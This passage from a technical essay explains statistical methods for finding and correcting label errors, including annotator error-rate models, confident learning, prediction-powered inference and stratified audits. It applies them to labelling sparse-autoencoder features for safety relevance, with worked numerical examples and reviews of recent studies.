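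The model assumes that feature $i$ has a true label $y_i$, which is $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. When the truth is $k$, annotator $m$ answers $j$ with probability $\theta_m(j \mid k)$. Annotators err independently of each other once the true label is fixed. The method then alternates between two steps, usually starting from the majority vote:

1. **Estimate the labels.** Given the current error rates and the answers $z_{im}$, calculate the probability $p_{ik}$ that feature $i$ has label $k$:

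$$p_{ik} \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

2. **Estimate the error rates.** Recalculate every rate, using those probabilities as fractional labels:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_{ik} \qquad \theta_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} p_{ik}}{\sum_i p_{ik}}$$

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Suppose 10% of features are relevant. One cautious annotator catches half of the relevant features and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Two eager annotators each catch 90% and wrongly flag 30%. Step 1 gives:

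| Cautious | Eager 1 | Eager 2 | Majority | Probability of being relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Relevant | 98% |
| Yes | Yes | No | Relevant | 70% |
| No | Yes | Yes | Relevant | 34% |
| Yes | No | No | Not relevant | 10% |

In the third row, the majority is probably wrong, because the eager annotators often flag irrelevant features. If these four features were the whole dataset, the expected number of relevant ones would be the sum of the last column, 2.12. The features that the cautious annotator flagged account for 1.79 of that, so step 2 would raise this annotator's estimated catch rate from 50% to 84%. Four features are far too few for a reliable estimate.

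With yes-or-no labels, the method needs at least three annotators. The model then has seven unknowns (the prevalence and two rates for each annotator), and the eight possible patterns of answers give seven independent frequencies. With two annotators, there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two language models and took the starting values from 400 human labels. With so few annotators, the starting values heavily influence the result, so the human labels probably determined most of it.

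*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when several models label the same items and each has its own bias. The method works less well when the models share a bias. When Kohli applied it to the nine judges, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. On a second dataset accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.5%, and on two others it hardly changed. Judges that repeat each other's mistakes agree often, which raises their estimated accuracy and gives their shared mistakes more weight. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that independent errors are often implausible for language models, because the models share training data, architectures and prompts.

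Safety teams will rarely have enough overlapping labels to use the method on experts. Estimating how often someone misses threats requires several people to label the same few dozen threats. DECODE's experts overlapped on fewer features than that in total, including features that weren't threats.

### Choosing which labels to recheck

Most features will have one label from one source, so a team has to decide which of them deserve a second look. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, proposed using a classifier's disagreement with the labels. The team trains the classifier on part of the labelled set and predicts the rest, rotating the parts so that every item gets a probability from a classifier that never saw its label. Each category $j$ then gets its own threshold, the average probability of $j$ among the items labelled $j$:

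$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j;x)$$

If an item has some other label but its probability of being $j$ reaches $t_j$, the method marks the item as probably a mislabelled $j$. (If several categories qualify, the likeliest one wins.)

The separate thresholds help with rare categories. Suppose features labelled "threat" have an average threat probability of 0.60, because the classifier was trained on few of them, while features labelled "irrelevant" have an average irrelevance probability of 0.95. A feature labelled "irrelevant" goes back to the expert if its threat probability is at least 0.60, while a feature labelled "threat" goes back only if its irrelevance probability is at least 0.95.

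The method assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on an item's true category. This assumption fails when annotators mislabel one kind of text, for example by labelling fiction about lying as "deception". A classifier trained on those labels learns the same error, so its predictions match the wrong labels and the method returns none of them for review.

Larson and Leach tested the method on the 40,000 test pages, where their review had found 11.8% of labels wrong or unsure. They tried it with eleven classifiers:

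| | Confident learning | Any label that differs from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rechecked labels that are wrong | 40–57% | 38–53% |
| Share of all wrong labels found | 10.5–23% | 23.5–38% |

Rechecking labels at random would find an error 11.8% of the time, so a reviewer would find errors much faster with either rule. The simpler rule found more errors at similar precision. With confident learning, the most accurate classifier found the fewest errors, perhaps because it had learned to reproduce the dataset's mistakes best.

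The results also show that a team shouldn't use the method to estimate how many labels are wrong. It put the error rate at 2% to 6%, well below the 11.8% found in the review. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) had people check the labels that confident learning flagged in ten well-known test sets, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of a set's labels were wrong. Larson and Leach's results suggest that such a lower bound can be far below the true error rate. In their dataset, the same procedure would have confirmed errors in only 1.2% to 2.7% of labels.

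A language model can do the rechecking when there is no classifier. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, used one to check labels for SAE features. Their SAE described words in context, using text embeddings and the probabilities that two language models assigned to each word, so its features were kinds of text that one model predicted better than the other. None of the labels concerned safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a label from up to 20 of the words that activated a feature most strongly, and in a second pass scored the label against the examples:

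| Score | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accurate and specific | Keep the label |
| 2 | Accurate, but misses a more specific pattern | Write a new label |
| 1 | Inaccurate, although the examples share a pattern | Write a new label |
| 0 | Inaccurate, and the examples share no pattern | Discard the feature |
| −1 | The examples form two groups | Write one label for each |

Tjuatja and Neubig then checked the surviving labels themselves. They rewrote those that were slightly wrong and discarded features whose labels they couldn't fix, for instance because fewer than ten examples matched.

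The score of 2 is a good idea for safety features because it would prompt the model to check, for example, whether the label "deception" for feature 5120 could be narrowed to "fiction about lying". But both passes used the same model and only examples that activated the feature, so the second pass could easily repeat the first one's mistakes. The human check was also imperfect, since one published label still ends with the separator that Claude was supposed to put between two labels when the examples formed two groups.

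### Estimating a total from an audit sample

Rechecking suspicious labels improves those labels but cannot show how many errors remain, because suspicious labels are not typical. A team can estimate the remaining errors with an audit sample, which is a random set of items that experts label without seeing the machine's labels. The team does not use these expert labels for training.

The simplest estimate of how many features are relevant ignores the classifier and uses the experts' share. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine the two sources and still get a valid confidence interval. Let $f$ be the classifier's label and $Y$ the expert's, each 1 for "relevant" and 0 otherwise. With $n$ audited items and $N$ items that only the classifier has labelled, the estimate is

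$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j)-Y_j\bigr)$$

The first term is the share of items that the classifier flags, and the second corrects for how much it over-flags in the audit sample. The 95% interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two variances are those of the classifier's errors and of its labels.

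Suppose a classifier flags 3% of an SAE's 16,384 features. In a random sample of 400, the classifier flags 12 features and the experts flag 8, including 7 that the classifier also flags. The classifier over-flags by 4 in 400, or 1%, so the corrected estimate is 2%, or about 330 features. It made six errors in the sample, which gives $\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-Y} = 0.0149$ and an interval of plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. The expert labels alone also give 2%, but with an interval of plus or minus 1.4 points. Using the classifier therefore narrowed the interval about as much as 100 extra expert labels would have. Both the interval and this gain are rough because they are based on only six errors.

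The gain is small because the classifier makes almost as many errors as there are relevant features. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula in which, for rare categories, the uncertainty from the audit sample depends mainly on the share of items the classifier gets wrong, whereas the uncertainty of expert labels alone depends mainly on the prevalence. A poor classifier can therefore make the estimate less precise than expert labels alone. The labeller from the previous section had 90% recall but flagged 2% of irrelevant features. At a prevalence of 1%, its corrected interval would be about 1.4 times as wide as the one from expert labels alone.

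A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying every $f$ in the formula by a number $\lambda$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, with the right $\lambda$, the estimate's variance is never larger than it would be with the human labels alone. When $N$ is large, the right $\lambda$ is close to $\text{Cov}(f,Y)/\text{Var}(f)$. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.58 and the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 1.0 point. This interval is slightly optimistic because the team has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same 400 labels.

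Ordinary confidence intervals lose their coverage guarantee if a team checks them after each batch of labels and stops once they are narrow enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that stay valid in this case, and uses the machine's labels to choose which items people should audit. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a language model's probabilities, instead of only its most likely label, can change how precise the corrected estimates are.

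When there are several categories, each needs its own correction, because a classifier may over-flag violence and under-flag deception. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used a separate estimate for each task, model and setup to correct the errors of a program that extracts answers from model output. According to *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), the uncertainty from the human sample depends on what the tuned machine labels leave unexplained. The category where the classifier predicts the experts' labels least accurately should therefore get the most audit labels.

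These methods correct the total but don't identify which of the 492 features were wrongly flagged. They also assume the experts' labels are always correct. If the rubric has no rule for fiction, the audit will precisely estimate the wrong quantity.

### Features that nobody flagged

For a safety team, it is often more important to know how many relevant features are among the 15,892 that the classifier did not flag. The audit sample contained too few relevant features to estimate this precisely. The classifier flagged seven of the eight, a recall of 88%, but the 95% interval runs from 47% to nearly 100%.

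Auditing a small sample of unflagged features puts only a loose limit on how many relevant ones the classifier missed. If an expert reads 200 at random and finds no misses, the team can rule out only miss rates above about 1.5%, since a rate of 1.5% would still produce that result about 5% of the time ($0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$). About 240 of the 15,892 unflagged features could therefore be relevant. If 7 in 12 of the 492 flagged features are relevant, as in the audit sample, the classifier has found about 287, and its recall could be as low as 55%.

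| Unflagged features audited, with no misses | Relevant features that could still be unflagged | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 236 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 16 | 95% |

Reading 3,000 features would take about 40 hours at the pace of DECODE's second stage, and a single miss would raise the upper limit again.

Stratified sampling can estimate the number of missed features more precisely for the same effort if the expert checks a larger share of the likely misses. Suppose the classifier missed 60 relevant features, and 50 of them are among the 892 unflagged features closest to its cutoff. A random sample of 400 unflagged features would contain only one or two of the 60. If the expert instead reads 200 of the 892 and 200 of the other 15,000, the sample should contain about 11, and the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 48 to about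 30.

The team must then weight the results, because each miss in the first group represents about 4.5 features and each miss in the second represents 75. The second group still accounts for most of the uncertainty. If the classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of feature, such as the "Portuguese events" feature that mattered for cyberattacks, those misses are in the second group, and the team will probably not find them with 200 labels.

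Targeted searches can find more safety-relevant features that the classifier missed. An expert can read unflagged features that rank highly on new contrastive pairs, or on which a second classifier disagrees with the first. The missed features found this way can go straight into the seed set, but they can't be used to estimate how many others remain, because the search was not random.

Human annotators also miss labels that apply. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) examined labels for speakers' attributes, such as being male or vegetarian, in short multilingual texts. Annotators chose all the labels that applied to each of more than 10,000 texts, and an expert then reviewed texts where a language model disagreed with them. In the reviewed texts, the annotators' precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but their recall was often around 0.5. One annotator, for example, overlooked "vegetarian"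 for a speaker who complained in Italian that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Recall over all the texts was probably higher, since the review focused on disagreements, although the review would also have missed any label that both the annotators and the model overlooked. For safety features, it would be sensible to ask annotators about one category at a time and have a language model look for omissions afterwards.

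### What happens when researchers apply the corrections

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested corrections of this kind on 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies. They used 13 million labels from 18 language models to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even with the best models' labels, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. A team comparing how often two models produce deceptive text would be running the same kind of test.

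When some human labels were added to the machine labels without a correction, tests still reported a difference in 30% to 38% of cases where none existed, although they were designed to do so in 5%. A correction called confidence-driven inference reduced this rate to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But tests using the corrections also missed far more real differences than tests on the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points.

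With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the tests found false differences about 10% of the time. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall share of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used language models. Machine labels from strong models reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion only when there were very few human labels.

This seems to conflict with the guarantee that a tuned correction is never less precise than human labels alone, possibly because the guarantee assumes the right $\lambda$ and researchers usually estimate such settings from few labels. The comparison may also make the human labels look better than they are, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as error-free. Still, it would be prudent for a safety team to report the estimate from its expert labels alone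 next to the corrected one.

Baumann and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing which texts people should label, and found only minor differences. This is weak evidence against targeted sampling for safety work, because relevant items may be far rarer there than in most of the tasks they studied.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports a better result for directing human effort to likely errors. Its two datasets pair English sentences with logical formulas, and about 42% of the annotations were wrong. With language models choosing what to review, an annotator could reach 90% accuracy after reading 20% of one dataset and 5% of the other. An annotator who reads 5% of a dataset can't correct errors in 42% of it, so the language models presumably supplied many of the corrections. Model-supplied corrections are easier to trust for logical formulas, which have fairly definite right answers,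 than for a label such as "deception".
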